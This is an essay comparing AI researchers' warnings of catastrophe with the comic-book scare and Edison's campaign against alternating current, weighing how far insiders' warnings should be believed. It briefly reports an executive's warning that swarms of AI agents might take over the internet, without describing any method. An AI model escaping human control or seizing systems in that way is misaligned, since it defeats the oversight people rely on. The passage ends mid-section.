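# When the makers of a technology raise the alarm: AI researchers' warnings compared with past technology panics

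## Who raises an alarm and why it matters

New technologies have often provoked public alarm. Printed novels, recorded music, films and comic books all drew warnings that they would corrupt the young or cheapen culture. Historians and sociologists usually trace such alarms to people outside the trade, such as clergy, parents, journalists and campaigners. By contrast, many of the best-known warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) come from people who research, build and sell it. The gravest of these warnings are about catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers most or all people.

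People could believe the warnings because they come from the technology's makers, or suspect advertising for the same reason. Alarm may also have spread among AI researchers much as it spreads through any other group. To choose between these views, it helps to know how panics normally start and how to judge how much a particular person's warning should change anyone's mind.

### Moral panics and the people who start them

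The American sociologist Howard Becker argued in *Outsiders* (1963) that rules against deviant behaviour exist because someone works to create them. He used the term "moral entrepreneurs" for people or groups who campaign to have something condemned or banned as a moral wrong. Stanley Cohen took up the idea in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted to seaside scuffles between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. A moral panic, in the sense that developed from Cohen's work, is a surge of public alarm, out of proportion to the harm, about a supposed threat to a society's values.

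*Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) identifies the four sets of agents in Cohen's account. The mass media exaggerate what happened and predict worse. Moral entrepreneurs campaign. Police, courts and politicians look for evidence of the threat and propose harsh measures, all in the name of public opinion, the fourth agent. Cohen's account also includes "socially accredited experts", who offer diagnoses and solutions once the alarm is under way, so expert support alone does not distinguish a sound warning from a panic. But these experts were diagnosing other people's behaviour and had not made the thing that caused the alarm.

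Where do panics start? Critcher sets out three accounts that the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda compared:

- Grassroots: a panic grows out of anxieties, about real or imagined threats, that are already widespread among ordinary people.
- Interest groups: people in the middle ranks of power and status, such as professional associations, religious bodies and the police, press an issue that matters to them.
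- Elites: a powerful group stirs up fear that it knows to be exaggerated, to draw attention away from problems it cannot or will not solve.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda thought elites marginal. In their view the most effective panics combine popular feeling with middle-class agitation.

None of this settles whether the feared thing is dangerous. Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009), in *Moral Panics*, say that a threat can be real and the alarm about it still excessive. Methamphetamine is harmful, for example, but news reports that trying it once brings "instant addiction" were still part of a scare. Disproportion is central to the concept of moral panic and is also the hardest part to establish. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, notes that outside observers almost always apply the label to people who would reject it, and that disputes about proportion tend to be hard to resolve when they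 concern a potential threat as well as actual conduct. Garland's cautionary example is Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown. Jenkins set out to show the same of child pornography on the internet, but after investigating, he concluded that the problem was real and neglected.

Judging whether an alarm is disproportionate is even harder when it concerns catastrophic AI risk. An investigator of street crime can at least count robberies and compare the count with the headlines, but there are no human extinctions to count. Calling the AI alarm a moral panic therefore assumes an answer to the disputed question of how large the danger is. Sociologists have a more neutral term, "claims-maker", for anyone who publicly asserts that something is a social problem, whether or not they are right. An AI researcher who warns of catastrophe is a claims-maker,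 but it takes further argument to show that the researcher is also a moral entrepreneur or is taking part in a panic.

### Outsiders and makers

In the usual account of technology panics, the makers play little part in raising the alarm. Grady's *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, published by a think tank sympathetic to the technology industry, describes a cycle. At first only inventors, other innovators and specialists know about a new tool, and fear stays low. Then alarmists hear of it. Established industries that feel threatened join in, policymakers repeat the fears, and journalists find that the fears sell. Alarm peaks and then subsides as the public gets used to the tool. Grady's examples include a fifteenth-century abbot who defended hand-copying against the printing press, and the American musicians' union, which in 1942 stopped its members from making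 records.

Grady was arguing against new rules for generative AI, and the choice of cases suits that argument. Fears about novels, records and films did fade. Asbestos and leaded petrol would have produced a different curve. The cycle also has no place for a maker who raises the alarm, although one of Grady's own examples is such a case. Grady cites "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in 2000, as alarmism that later looked foolish. Bill Joy, who wrote it, was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems.

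So the contrast between outsiders who panic and makers who stay calm was never perfect, but it fairly describes most earlier cases. AI departs from it on a different scale. In September 2026, Veiga reported for the Associated Press that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wanted the industry to slow down (*New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate*, 2026). Amodei cautioned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. A few days earlier, two former Anthropic safety researchers had complained publicly that threats to humanity's existence were getting too little attention. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) included the chief executive of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, among those warning of "serious" risks.

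In this comparison, an insider is someone who researches, builds or sells the technology they warn about, so the term covers people in very different positions.

University researchers know the methods and the published results, and may know them better than anyone in a company, but they often can't see the newest systems before release. They have a financial interest in winning grants and a reputational interest in being early and right, but those with tenure can say alarming things without asking permission.

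Employees of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, see things outsiders cannot, including unreleased systems, internal test results, and the deadlines under which colleagues make decisions about safety, though each employee usually sees only part of this. Their pay, which often includes shares, depends on the company's success, and confidentiality obligations limit what they can show to anyone who doubts them.

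Executives see the most of the company, including its plans and finances, though they rely on their staff for much of the technical detail. They also raise money and deal with governments, so anything they say in public about the power of the product is also a statement to investors.

AI researchers who raise an alarm can claim expertise, but it may not cover everything they warn about. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), defines an expert as someone with a substantial body of true beliefs in a domain and the skill to answer new questions within it. Someone who knows how to train a language model meets that standard on questions about training language models. It is less clear that they meet it on whether some later system will escape human control, because that also depends on how companies, governments and criminals behave. An insider's knowledge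 helps with part of the question, and people who trust the warnings and people who don't disagree partly over how large that part is.

### Three readings of an insider's warning

On the credibility reading, insiders warn because they have seen something worrying. They understand the technology, and bad news about it usually hurts them, so they probably have a reason when they speak up. If this is right, we would expect people with more relevant knowledge to be more alarmed, and their alarm to grow when tests go badly and ease when they go well. We would also expect people who work on separate lines of evidence to have similar worries, and insiders to keep warning even when it harms them.

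Some evidence suggests that makers tend to favour their own products, which gives their warnings force. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions about the drug, compared with 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. Companies may have paid to study the more promising drugs, so the gap does not prove distortion. But a reader who knows these figures will take notice when a company's own study is unfavourable.

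On the promotion reading, AI companies can benefit from alarm, because a product that might end civilisation must be very powerful. Serazio (2026) makes this case in the business press in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, and *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes an inverted moral panic, led by the makers. Garland recounts an earlier example, in which producers of acid house records tried to provoke a moral panic about the drug Ecstasy at raves because the outrage was free publicity. If AI warnings work in the same way, they should come mostly from people with something to sell, and cluster around fundraising rounds, product launches and legislative hearings. The people giving them should emphasise dangers that make the technology seem powerful, say little about defects that make it seem shoddy, and avoid any action that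 would seriously hurt the company. Researchers with no commercial stake should be less alarmed than executives.

A third possibility is that the alarm comes from a social process rather than from superior knowledge or salesmanship. People who worry about AI may go to work on it because they worry. That would be a selection effect, in which a group's views reflect who joins it or gets heard rather than what members learn there. Colleagues also persuade one another, and shared books and films supply the scenarios. Sociologists make a broader version of this argument when they describe a "risk society" preoccupied with hazards of its own making. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records two speakers who held that fiction and culture have conditioned people to fear AI, and one who attributed talk of existential risk to male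 status anxiety about machines that might be cleverer. Three speakers' opinions are too few to show how common or how correct the explanation is, but it can be tested. If it is right, alarm should follow workplaces, friendships and reading lists more closely than technical findings, many of those who warn should have been worried before they had any inside knowledge, and equally knowledgeable people in other circles should be unmoved.

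These readings can all be partly true, even of one person. An executive may know a good deal, profit from saying it, and have picked up the worry from friends fifteen years ago. But different evidence counts against different readings. An employee who resigns and gives up a fortune is hard to explain as promotion but fits the social reading, because people make sacrifices for beliefs they picked up from friends. Agreement between groups that have had little contact counts against the social reading and in favour of credibility.

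### How much a warning should count

Judgments of credibility are vague without numbers. The standard tool for quantifying them is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the evidence is a maker's warning, and the claim is that the danger is real.

Suppose that, before any warning, a certain kind of technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Suppose too that its makers would warn 80% of the time when the danger is real and 40% of the time when it is not, perhaps because some of them are nervous and some like the attention. A warning is then twice as likely when the danger is real, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. Of 1,000 such technologies, 100 are dangerous, and makers warn about 80 of them. The other 900 are safe, and makers warn about 360 of them. Of the 440 warnings, 80 are right, so a warning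 raises the probability of danger from 10% to about 18%.

If makers of safe technologies instead warn only 10% of the time, because a false alarm would embarrass them or cost them sales, there are still 80 correct warnings but only 90 false ones. The ratio is now 8, and the probability that a warning is correct is 80 out of 170, or about 47%.

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often the makers of harmless technologies warn about them. Improving the makers' ability to detect danger changes the result little. If they warned every time the danger was real, and still raised false alarms 40% of the time, the probability would reach only about 22%. The result depends more on how often they would have given the same warning if nothing had been wrong. The promotion reading is a claim about that false-alarm rate. In its most extreme form, it holds that companies would issue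 the warning whether or not the danger existed, which makes the ratio 1 and leaves the probability at 10%. The probability does not fall below 10%, because a motive to exaggerate makes the warning weaker evidence of danger but is not evidence of safety.

A costly signal is an act, such as giving up a job or delaying a profitable product, that someone would be unlikely to take if they did not believe what they were saying. Such a sacrifice can lower the false-alarm rate by screening out insincere people, but it does not screen out those who are sincere and mistaken. Suppose that 60% of insiders would come to believe in the danger if it were real, that 30% would come to believe in it if it were not, and that only believers ever make the sacrifice needed to speak. If believers are equally willing to make that sacrifice in both cases, an insider is twice as likely to give a warning when the danger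 is real as when it is not, however large the sacrifice.

### When five witnesses count as one

Warnings about AI often come with a list of names. Whether a long list is strong evidence depends on how the people on it came to their view.

A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. Five independent warnings, each with a ratio of 2, multiply the odds by 2⁵ = 32, which brings them to 32 to 9, a probability of about 78%. Weak warnings add up quickly if each person has examined the evidence for themselves. If all five are repeating one source, the odds only double, and the probability is about 18%.

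Goldman proves this using a guru with blind followers. The likelihood ratio for two believers is the first believer's ratio multiplied by a second ratio. This second ratio is the chance that the second person agrees with the first when the claim is true, divided by the chance that they agree when it is false. A blind follower always agrees, so the second ratio is 1 and the follower adds no evidence. Someone who agrees with the guru 80% of the time, whether the guru is right or wrong, also adds nothing, because 0.8 divided by 0.8 is 1. The second person adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong.

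Goldman describes two ways to meet that condition. The second person may have separate evidence, as when two laboratories run different experiments. Or the second person may start from the first one's reasons, look hard for flaws in them, and accept them only after failing to find any. The second way matters a good deal for AI because much of the case for catastrophe consists of arguments that anyone can read. A researcher who accepts those arguments after reading them, but would have rejected them if they were bad, is a partly independent witness. Suppose four such readers, each checking separately, agree with the original source 90% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Each reader's agreement multiplies the odds that the source is right by 1.5. Together with the original warning, the four bring the probability to about 53%, well above 18% and well short of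 78%.

Philosophers dispute how general Goldman's principle is. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that it is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption, but agrees that going by the number of people on each side is often a bad idea. Jennifer Lackey objects that a person who relies on someone else's opinion may have checked it, or at least checked whether the source is reliable, and that this deserves some weight. Barnett discusses her objection in *Belief Dependence* and accepts the point about checking, but keeps the principle in a revised form. Under the revision, when one could have predicted with certainty that two people would agree, their shared belief is worth only as much as one of their beliefs alone.

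In Barnett's best example, Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements, while millions of other people judge by its strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and in the simplest version of the case, nobody misapplies either. Dawn says that a passing chicken is female, and the millions all say that it is male. An onlooker should consider the two answers about equally likely, because the millions are all using the same method. They are competent and haven't copied anyone, but if their method is wrong about this chicken, they are all wrong.

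A petition signed by a thousand AI researchers could reflect many independent judgments or many people relying on the same evidence. Readers can't tell which from the number of signatures. They would need to know whether the signatories had run different experiments, worked on different systems, or tried to refute the argument before signing.

### Five questions, and the limits of comparison

Readers can use the arithmetic to help decide what to ask about any alarm, whether it comes from a campaigner against comic books or the head of an AI company.

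1. Knowledge: what did the people who warned know that others did not, and did it bear on the danger they described?
2. Cost: what did they give up by speaking?
3. Gain: what did the warning earn them, in money, standing or influence over the rules?
4. Independence: had they reached the view separately, or were they passing on someone else's?
5. Outcome: how did it turn out?

The last question is often hard to answer, because heeding a warning can remove the evidence that it was right. Goode and Ben-Yehuda list the Y2K problem among exaggerated fears. This was the worry that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000 because of how they stored dates. Many experts shared it, and the failures turned out to be minor and scattered. But companies and governments had by then spent years repairing their software, so the small number of failures fits a false alarm about as well as it fits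 a successful repair. Their example of swine flu is easier to judge. In 1976 American officials feared a pandemic and had a quarter of the population vaccinated before abandoning the programme as unnecessary. The pandemic did not come, even though three quarters of the population had not been vaccinated.

Four past alarms are useful comparisons with AI because they differ in who raised them. The campaigners against comic books in the late 1940s and early 1950s did not make comics. Thomas Edison, who warned that alternating current would kill people, sold the competing electrical system. The atomic scientists had helped build the bomb they warned about. The biologists who called for a pause in recombinant DNA research in 1974 were proposing to stop experiments of their own.

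These four cases were chosen for their variety, so they can't show how often insiders' alarms are justified. If three of the four had been justified, it would not follow that insiders are right 75% of the time, or that the AI alarm has a 75% chance of being right. Estimating a rate would require a fair sample of all the warnings that makers have given about their own work, and no such sample exists. Histories mostly cover warnings that led to a law, a weapon or a moratorium, and little record remains of engineers who voiced fears about something that turned out to be harmless.

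## The comic-book scare of 1948 to 1954

In the early 1950s, more than 95% of American elementary-school children regularly read comic books, and Americans bought nearly a billion new comics a year, according to Carol Tilley, a professor of library science, writing in Boing Boing (2013). Most comics cost ten cents, so a child could buy one without asking a parent. Publishers sold more and more crime and horror comics alongside superheroes and funny animals. By the spring of 1954 they were printing over 30 million crime and horror comics a month, about a fifth of the total, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955).

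The campaign against these comics had most of the usual features of a moral panic. Churches listed offending titles, magazines spread the alarm, and senators held televised hearings. But the campaign's best-known figure was a psychiatrist with more than twenty years of clinical experience, which suggests that moralists are not the only people who start panics.

### Lists, burnings and magazine articles

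Complaints about comics began well before 1948. *The Eye Is the Window for the Soul* (Ash, 2025) dates the movement from May 1940, when Sterling North, literary editor of the *Chicago Daily News*, published the editorial "A National Disgrace". North claimed to have examined 108 periodicals from Chicago newsstands and judged 70% of them unfit for any respectable newspaper. North, who wrote children's books himself, predicted that comics would produce a more ferocious generation and recommended good children's books as the cure.

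Catholic bishops had already founded the National Organization for Decent Literature, which drew up lists of disapproved titles and told parishes how to send members to question newsdealers. *Superman* and *Sensation Comics* were both listed for a time. Bishop John Noll explained to the publisher of *Sensation Comics* that its heroine, Wonder Woman, was "not sufficiently dressed". Some Catholic schools took part in burning comics. Noll also hoped that the Postmaster General would deny cheap mailing rates to indecent magazines, but in 1946 the Supreme Court ruled that the office had no such power.

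Interest faded during the war and revived in 1948. That year the Supreme Court struck down a New York law against publications made up of stories of bloodshed, because its wording was too vague. Ash argues that defeats in court pushed the campaign towards local committees. The most influential was in Cincinnati, led by the Methodist minister Jesse Murrell. Its members rated comics on a scale from "No Objection" to "Very Objectionable", and *Parents' Magazine* published the ratings nationally. Although this was a parents' campaign, a psychology professor at the University of Cincinnati had drawn up the criteria.

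Magazines gave the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham a national audience. In March 1948 *Collier's* ran Judith Crist's "Horror in the Nursery", which is on the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund's *Further Reading* list. Two months later the *Saturday Review of Literature* printed Wertham's own article, "The Comics … Very Funny". According to the Kirby Museum's *David Wigransky for the Defense*, the article began with a series of violent crimes by children.

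Wertham joined the campaign late, eight years after North, as the accredited experts do in Stanley Cohen's account, but he became its leading claims-maker. He was also a moral entrepreneur, since he spent years pressing for restrictions on sales.

### What Wertham knew

Wertham, who was born in Germany, started his American career at the Johns Hopkins psychiatric clinic in the 1920s. He then moved to New York, where he worked at Bellevue Hospital and helped to found a low-cost clinic in Harlem, according to Tilley (2019) in *Comic book readers at the center of Fredric Wertham's lies*. By the 1940s he spent much of his time on children whom schools, police and courts had identified as delinquent. His reputation came from work other than his writing on comics. According to Allen (2010) in *Seduction of the Innocent*, an article from the Library of Congress, his research on how segregation harmed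 children played a part in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the case that ended legal segregation in American schools.

Wertham had never made a comic, but that was not an obvious handicap. The dispute was about what comics did to children, and a children's doctor could judge that better than someone who knew how comics were made. His method was flawed, however. Almost all his young patients read comics, and he took their reading to be both a cause and a symptom of their problems. But almost all other children read comics too. If 95% of delinquents and 95% of law-abiding children read comics, the likelihood ratio is 1, so knowing that a child reads comics doesn't help a doctor predict whether the child will steal.

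Wertham relied on what individual children told their doctors, so his conclusions depended heavily on whether he reported it accurately. A better study would have compared heavy readers with light readers from similar homes.

Fredric Wertham's *Seduction of the Innocent*, published in 1954 to coincide with the Senate hearings, argued that crime comics damaged children's moral, social, physical and mental development. He defined crime comics so broadly that a comic qualified if a cowboy bled in a fight or one cartoon animal hit another on the head. He opposed outright censorship but wanted the government to restrict sales to younger readers.

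The University of Illinois' *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!*, an account of Tilley's research, records that the *New York Times* praised the book as a "commendable use of the professional mind" and that the National Education Association chose it as book of the year. Neither could have checked the evidence, because the book had no citations or bibliography and the case notes were private.

### What Tilley found in the files

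Wertham died in 1981, and the Library of Congress kept his papers closed to nearly all researchers until 2010. Tilley went there that year to read letters from librarians, because Wertham had implied that many of them wrote to him to complain about comics. She found about a dozen, but she also began to recognise children from the book in the files. She typed their words into her laptop and later, in her hotel room, found that they did not match the printed versions. Thinking she might have mistyped, she photocopied parts of the files and compared them with the book more closely. She published the results in the journal *Information & Culture* in 2012.

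Some of the changes removed other explanations for a child's behaviour. Wertham blamed the truancy of Dorothy, aged 13, on her admiration for the jungle heroine Sheena and on crime comics. He left out that she had a reading disability, belonged to a gang and had run away from home. He also did not say that he had never met Dorothy, who was a patient of his colleague Hilde Mosse.

In another case Wertham presented a 13-year-old, on probation for a sexual offence against another boy, as a devoted reader of *Batman*. He did not mention that, according to the notes, the boy preferred *Superman*, *Crime Does Not Pay* and war comics, and that the other boy had earlier assaulted him.

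Other changes made the evidence look more plentiful than it was. A 15-year-old called Carlisle told his doctors that one comic was instructive about burglaries and hold-ups. In the book, Carlisle's remarks appear to come from five boys of different ages, in different settings. Wertham also had a statement from Carlisle about learning robbery from films ("Movies help a lot"), but did not use it.

In her 2019 lecture Tilley discussed three more children. One of them, Richard, appears in the book as Gerald, who turns and shoots at a policeman with an air gun. According to the clinic's notes, a different boy fired. Another, Ralph, had tied a rope round a younger boy's neck and pulled it tight. The book's account of this roughly matches the written report, but no one at the clinic had met Ralph. Wertham wrote that the boy had learned such behaviour from the murders and robberies in comics, and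 left out Ralph's point that Batman and Superman catch the murderers and robbers.

She concluded that Wertham "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence", as quoted in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wertham, Fredric*. She also found passages that he had copied faithfully, and Ash notes that she remained "conflicted" about Wertham, whose concern for children she thought was genuine. He is a more useful example than a plain fraud would be, because he seems to have believed in the danger and to have altered the evidence anyway.

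Tilley's discovery largely discredits the best-known evidence that comics were harmful, though it does not prove that they were harmless. It also weakens the claims of everyone who had relied on Wertham without being able to check his evidence. North and the bishops had reached their views before him, but they had mostly objected to comics as vulgar and indecent, and had no clinical evidence about delinquency.

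### The publishers before the Senate

The senators knew none of this when their subcommittee on juvenile delinquency met in New York in April 1954. According to CBLDF, Wertham told them that he was "just a doctor" and could not prescribe the remedy, but that comics were a "public-health problem" and that it should be possible to keep them from children under 15.

Comics had expert defenders too. The psychiatrist Lauretta Bender and the children's literature specialist Josette Frank thought comics could do children good. But they were also editorial advisers to National Comics, the publisher of *Superman*, and opponents called them paid apologists. Wertham had no such tie to the industry, though he stood to gain from sales of his new book.

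The best-known denial came from William M. Gaines, the head of Entertaining Comics (EC), who had asked to testify. He told the senators that he had been the first American to publish horror comics and that he was proud of them (*Testimony of William M. Gaines*). He said that "nobody has ever been ruined by a comic" and argued that delinquency came from a child's real surroundings, not from fiction.

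Gaines told the senators that he tried his stories out on children. When they asked how, he said he gave a story to the children of friends and asked whether they had enjoyed it and guessed the ending. Asked whether he had ever tested the stories' effects on children, he answered, "No, sir." He knew what would sell, but he knew no more than his critics about those effects.

Gaines also had trouble keeping his position consistent. He said that some EC stories had reduced racial prejudice among readers. Herbert Beaser, a lawyer for the subcommittee, asked why a comic that could teach tolerance could not also teach violence. Gaines replied that the stories against prejudice spelled out their message in the captions, while the horror stories had no message. Then Senator Estes Kefauver held up a cover showing a man with a bloody axe and a woman's severed head. Gaines said it was in good taste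 for a horror comic, but would have been in bad taste if the head had been held higher, so that blood dripped from the neck.

EC had revenue of about $80,000 a month at the time and a monthly profit of about $4,000. A publisher with that money at stake would probably deny harm whether or not there was any, so EC's denial was very weak evidence that comics were safe.

The subcommittee's report was more cautious than its hearings. The Senate Judiciary Committee accepted that delinquency had many causes and that research on comics was thin. It included a section on heavy reading of crime and horror comics as a symptom of emotional disturbance, which would mean that troubled children seek out such comics, not that the comics cause the trouble. Yet it also said that the mass media's influence as a significant factor could "scarcely be questioned". Ash agrees with the scholar David Park that the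 hearings were a show trial, although the senators insisted that they had begun with no preconceived opinions about new laws.

### Regulation without an admission

After the hearings, many wholesalers refused to carry EC's comics. Gaines called other publishers together and proposed an association that would, among other things, work with psychologists and educators to find out whether comics and delinquency were related. *"Operation Clean-Up" and After* (Mitchell, 2013) reports that the nine publishers present began by voting to ban the words "crime", "horror" and "terror" from titles, which would have ended Gaines's best sellers, and he walked out.

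In September 1954 the publishers announced the Comics Magazine Association of America, and in October its Comics Code. Its 41 provisions included rules that good must triumph over evil in every case and that no title could include "horror" or "terror". Reviewers inspected each story before publication and gave approved comics a seal. By late December they had rejected 126 stories and required changes to 5,656 panels. Charles Murphy, the New York magistrate in charge, said when he took the job that in nine years on the bench he had never heard anyone connected with a case blame a child's misdeeds on comics.

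The publishers had accepted strict rules but did not concede that their product did harm. John Goldwater, the association's president, said that most members had joined to clean up a few offenders and did not need regulating themselves. The publishers wanted to head off something worse, and they only partly succeeded. In a Gallup poll that November, 70% of respondents put some of the blame for teenage crime on comics. By the following July, thirteen states had banned crime, horror or sex comics or restricted their sale. Wertham called the code a publicity stunt and said that a comic without the seal was safer than one with it.

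Gaines cancelled his crime and horror titles and joined the association because distributors would not otherwise take his comics. He quarrelled with Murphy for ten months, then gave up comic books for magazines. Across the industry, estimated monthly sales fell from a high of 90 million copies in 1953 to about 40 million at the end of 1955. The trade paper *Printers' Ink* credited the drive against horror comics with the decline. Television may also have contributed, since one of the girls in Wertham's files was already reading fewer comics because her family had a set.

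### Experts who were not makers

Mosse, herself a psychiatrist, spread the alarm about comics to Germany through lectures and articles. Other media have also had learned critics. Ash places the comics scare in a longer history of worry about pictures displacing print. This history includes the historian Daniel Boorstin, who wrote in 1961 about the effects of mass-produced images and instant news, and the media scholar Neil Postman, who argued in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* that such images would replace the written word as the main way Americans understood their lives. Boorstin and Postman are milder cases than Wertham because they wrote books but did not lead campaigns.

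Wertham was an expert, and his expertise seemed relevant, so the fact that experts are warning about AI isn't enough to answer someone who dismisses their warnings as another moral panic. The AI warnings differ because some come from people who build the technology, while no publisher in Mitchell's history said that his own comics were dangerous.

The difference matters because makers so often deny harm. Suppose that 98% of the publishers of a harmless product would deny that it did harm, as would 90% of the publishers of a harmful one. A denial multiplies the odds that the product is harmful by 0.90 divided by 0.98, or about 0.92, which barely changes them. An admission multiplies them by 0.10 divided by 0.02, which is 5. These figures are invented, and they assume that admitting harm is bad for business. It plainly was for a comics publisher in 1954, but people who read AI warnings as promotion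 dispute that it is for an AI company.

Publishers criticized one another more readily. Dell, the largest, refused to join the new association. Dell's head, George Delacorte, complained that the association regulated questionable comics instead of eliminating them, and he would not lend Dell's name to publishers whose comics were "less worthy" than his own. Delacorte knew the trade as well as anyone, but Dell advertised its comics as clean and wholesome and stood to gain if parents came to fear other publishers' comics.

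## Edison's warnings about alternating current

In the 1880s Thomas Edison, like Delacorte, condemned his competitors' product, but he knew much more than Delacorte did about the dangers. Edison, who had opened a power station in New York in 1882, warned Americans that alternating current would kill them. He was right that people were dying, but the system he wanted the authorities to ban was also taking his customers.

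### Why high voltage was cheap

Direct current flows one way through a wire, while alternating current reverses direction many times a second. Either can light a lamp, but in the 1880s alternating current was much cheaper to send over long distances.

The power a wire carries equals the voltage (electrical pressure) multiplied by the current (rate of flow). Wires waste some power as heat, and the waste rises with the square of the current. Suppose a station sends 11,000 watts along a wire with a resistance of 0.1 ohms. At 110 volts the current is 100 amperes, and the wire wastes 100² × 0.1 = 1,000 watts. At 1,100 volts the current is only 10 amperes, and the waste falls to 10 watts. A company that raises the voltage can therefore use thinner copper wires or reach more distant customers.

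High voltage is too dangerous for homes, so the supplier has to lower it again before it reaches the customer. A transformer does this with two coils of wire around an iron core. A changing current in one coil produces a current in the other, at a voltage that depends on the number of turns in each. A steady direct current produces no current in the second coil, so Edison could not use transformers. He sent out current at the 110 volts his lamps needed, so his stations had to be within about a mile of his customers.

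According to Hughes's *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current* (1958), the industrialist George Westinghouse opened the first successful commercial alternating-current station in Buffalo in November 1886. By the end of 1887 he had 68 stations to Edison's 121. In late 1888 he claimed to have taken orders for 48,000 lamps in one month, more than the Edison company had reported selling in a year.

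### The company's pamphlet

Edison had doubts about alternating current before Westinghouse had taken much business from him. In November 1886 he told Edward Johnson, an executive of his company, that Westinghouse would "kill a customer within six months" of installing a system of any size. In notes for Johnson that month, he also argued that the system would waste too much power. A private remark to a colleague could not win customers, so it is better evidence of Edison's sincerity than anything he later published.

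The public campaign began early in 1888, when the Edison Electric Light Company issued *A Warning from the Edison Electric Light Co.* Danger was the fourth of the pamphlet's five "cautions", after Edison's patents, the worthlessness of competitors' guarantees, and the merits of his system as an investment. The company argued that high voltage threatened life, that alternating current increased the danger, and that a faulty transformer could let the street voltage into a house. It predicted that legislators would soon abolish the alternating-current system if it did not "die a natural death" first.

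Safety was evidently one of several sales arguments, but the point about transformers was reasonable. Elihu Thomson, an inventor at the competing Thomson-Houston company, had also advised against alternating current because of the danger. Hughes reports that Thomson changed his mind after finding a protective device for the transformer, and that his company began selling alternating-current equipment in 1887. Thomson also had a commercial interest, but unlike Edison, he softened his warning once he had a remedy.

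### Harold Brown and the electric chair

Harold Brown, an electrical engineer in New York, was the most active critic of alternating current. In June 1888, after several fatal accidents, Brown wrote to the *Evening Post* that the public was risking sudden death so that a corporation could pay "a little larger dividend". He asked the city to limit alternating current to 300 volts, which would have removed most of its advantage over long distances.

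Edison lent Brown his laboratory and an assistant, Arthur Kennelly. At Columbia College that July, Brown shocked a dog with up to 1,000 volts of direct current, which it survived, and then killed it with 330 volts of alternating current. Critics objected that the earlier shocks had weakened the dog, so a few days later Brown killed three more with alternating current alone. These experiments were evidence about which current was deadlier at a given voltage, but not about whether engineers could keep people from touching the wires.

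New York State was looking for a replacement for hanging. In December 1887 Edison wrote to Alfred Southwick, a dentist on the state commission studying the question, that he would gladly help abolish capital punishment. But if the state was going to execute people, he recommended the "alternating machines" made by Westinghouse. He said that even the slightest contact with their current caused instantaneous death.

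The legislature adopted electrocution in 1888 without specifying the type of current. That December, Brown killed four calves and a horse with alternating current at Edison's laboratory while Edison, reporters and members of the Medico-Legal Society watched. The society, a group of doctors and lawyers advising the state, then recommended alternating current. Brown soon offered in a circular to help anyone resist "the executioner's current", and the following spring he agreed to supply the state with generators for its executions.

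### How far Edison directed Brown

The Edison company was helping Brown, although he presented himself as independent. In January 1889 its treasurer, Frank Hastings, told Edison that Brown's circular had gone to mayors, insurers and leading businessmen in every American town with more than 5,000 people. The next month Hastings sent Brown a list of Missouri officials and asked him to mail a pamphlet to each.

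The Missouri request became public that August, when the *New York Sun* printed 45 letters taken from Brown's desk. In another letter, Brown asked Edison for a testimonial to show the mayor of Scranton, Pennsylvania, where he was pressing for a 300-volt limit, and Edison sent one. Brown also asked Edison to approve $5,000 towards buying Westinghouse generators for the executions and publicly testing one to discredit Westinghouse's efficiency claims. Brown wrote that the company's managers would not go ahead without Edison's word, and that the work would "apparently" be Thomson-Houston's. In June, Kennelly wrote "at Mr. Edison's instance" to suggest an experiment that would answer one of the legal objections to electrocution.

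Popular accounts give Edison a larger role than Hughes does. According to Scientific American's *The Westinghouse/Edison Rivalry*, Edison secretly paid Brown, and according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Edison vs. Westinghouse*, he demonstrated the lethal current to reporters himself. By 1888 Edison was mainly a consultant to the lighting companies and spent most of his time on other inventions. He denied under oath that he had been closely involved with Brown. Hughes found that Edison did not plan or supervise the animal experiments, but that he instructed Kennelly to take part, or at least allowed it. Hughes treats the stolen letters as genuine, partly because Brown offered a $500 reward for the thief, but he could not find the original of Brown's letter to Edison in the laboratory's archive.

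Historians at Rutgers University's Thomas A. Edison Papers conclude that Edison's lighting companies, "but not Edison himself", were crucial in obtaining the Westinghouse generator for the first execution. So the company helped run Brown's campaign, and Edison knew about it and vouched for Brown, but nobody has shown that he directed it. A mayor who received Brown's circular and then read Edison's warnings might have taken them for two independent opinions, even though the same company was promoting both.

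### Deaths in New York

Companies in New York had hung electric lines among telegraph and telephone wires, many of them abandoned. The insulation decayed in the weather. On 11 October 1889, a lineman named John Feeks was working on telegraph wires above a busy street when he touched one that was touching a high-voltage line several blocks away. The shock killed him, and his body hung burning in the wires for most of an hour while thousands watched.

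Three days later Lloyd Bryce, who edited the *North American Review*, asked Edison for an article on how to avoid such dangers. Edison's letter confirming their telegrams records Bryce's worry that the public would forget too much for the article to have its full effect if it missed the next issue. It appeared in November as *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*. Edison argued in it that high-voltage wires were killing people, that nobody could make alternating current safe, and that the authorities should restrict it. These three claims need separate answers.

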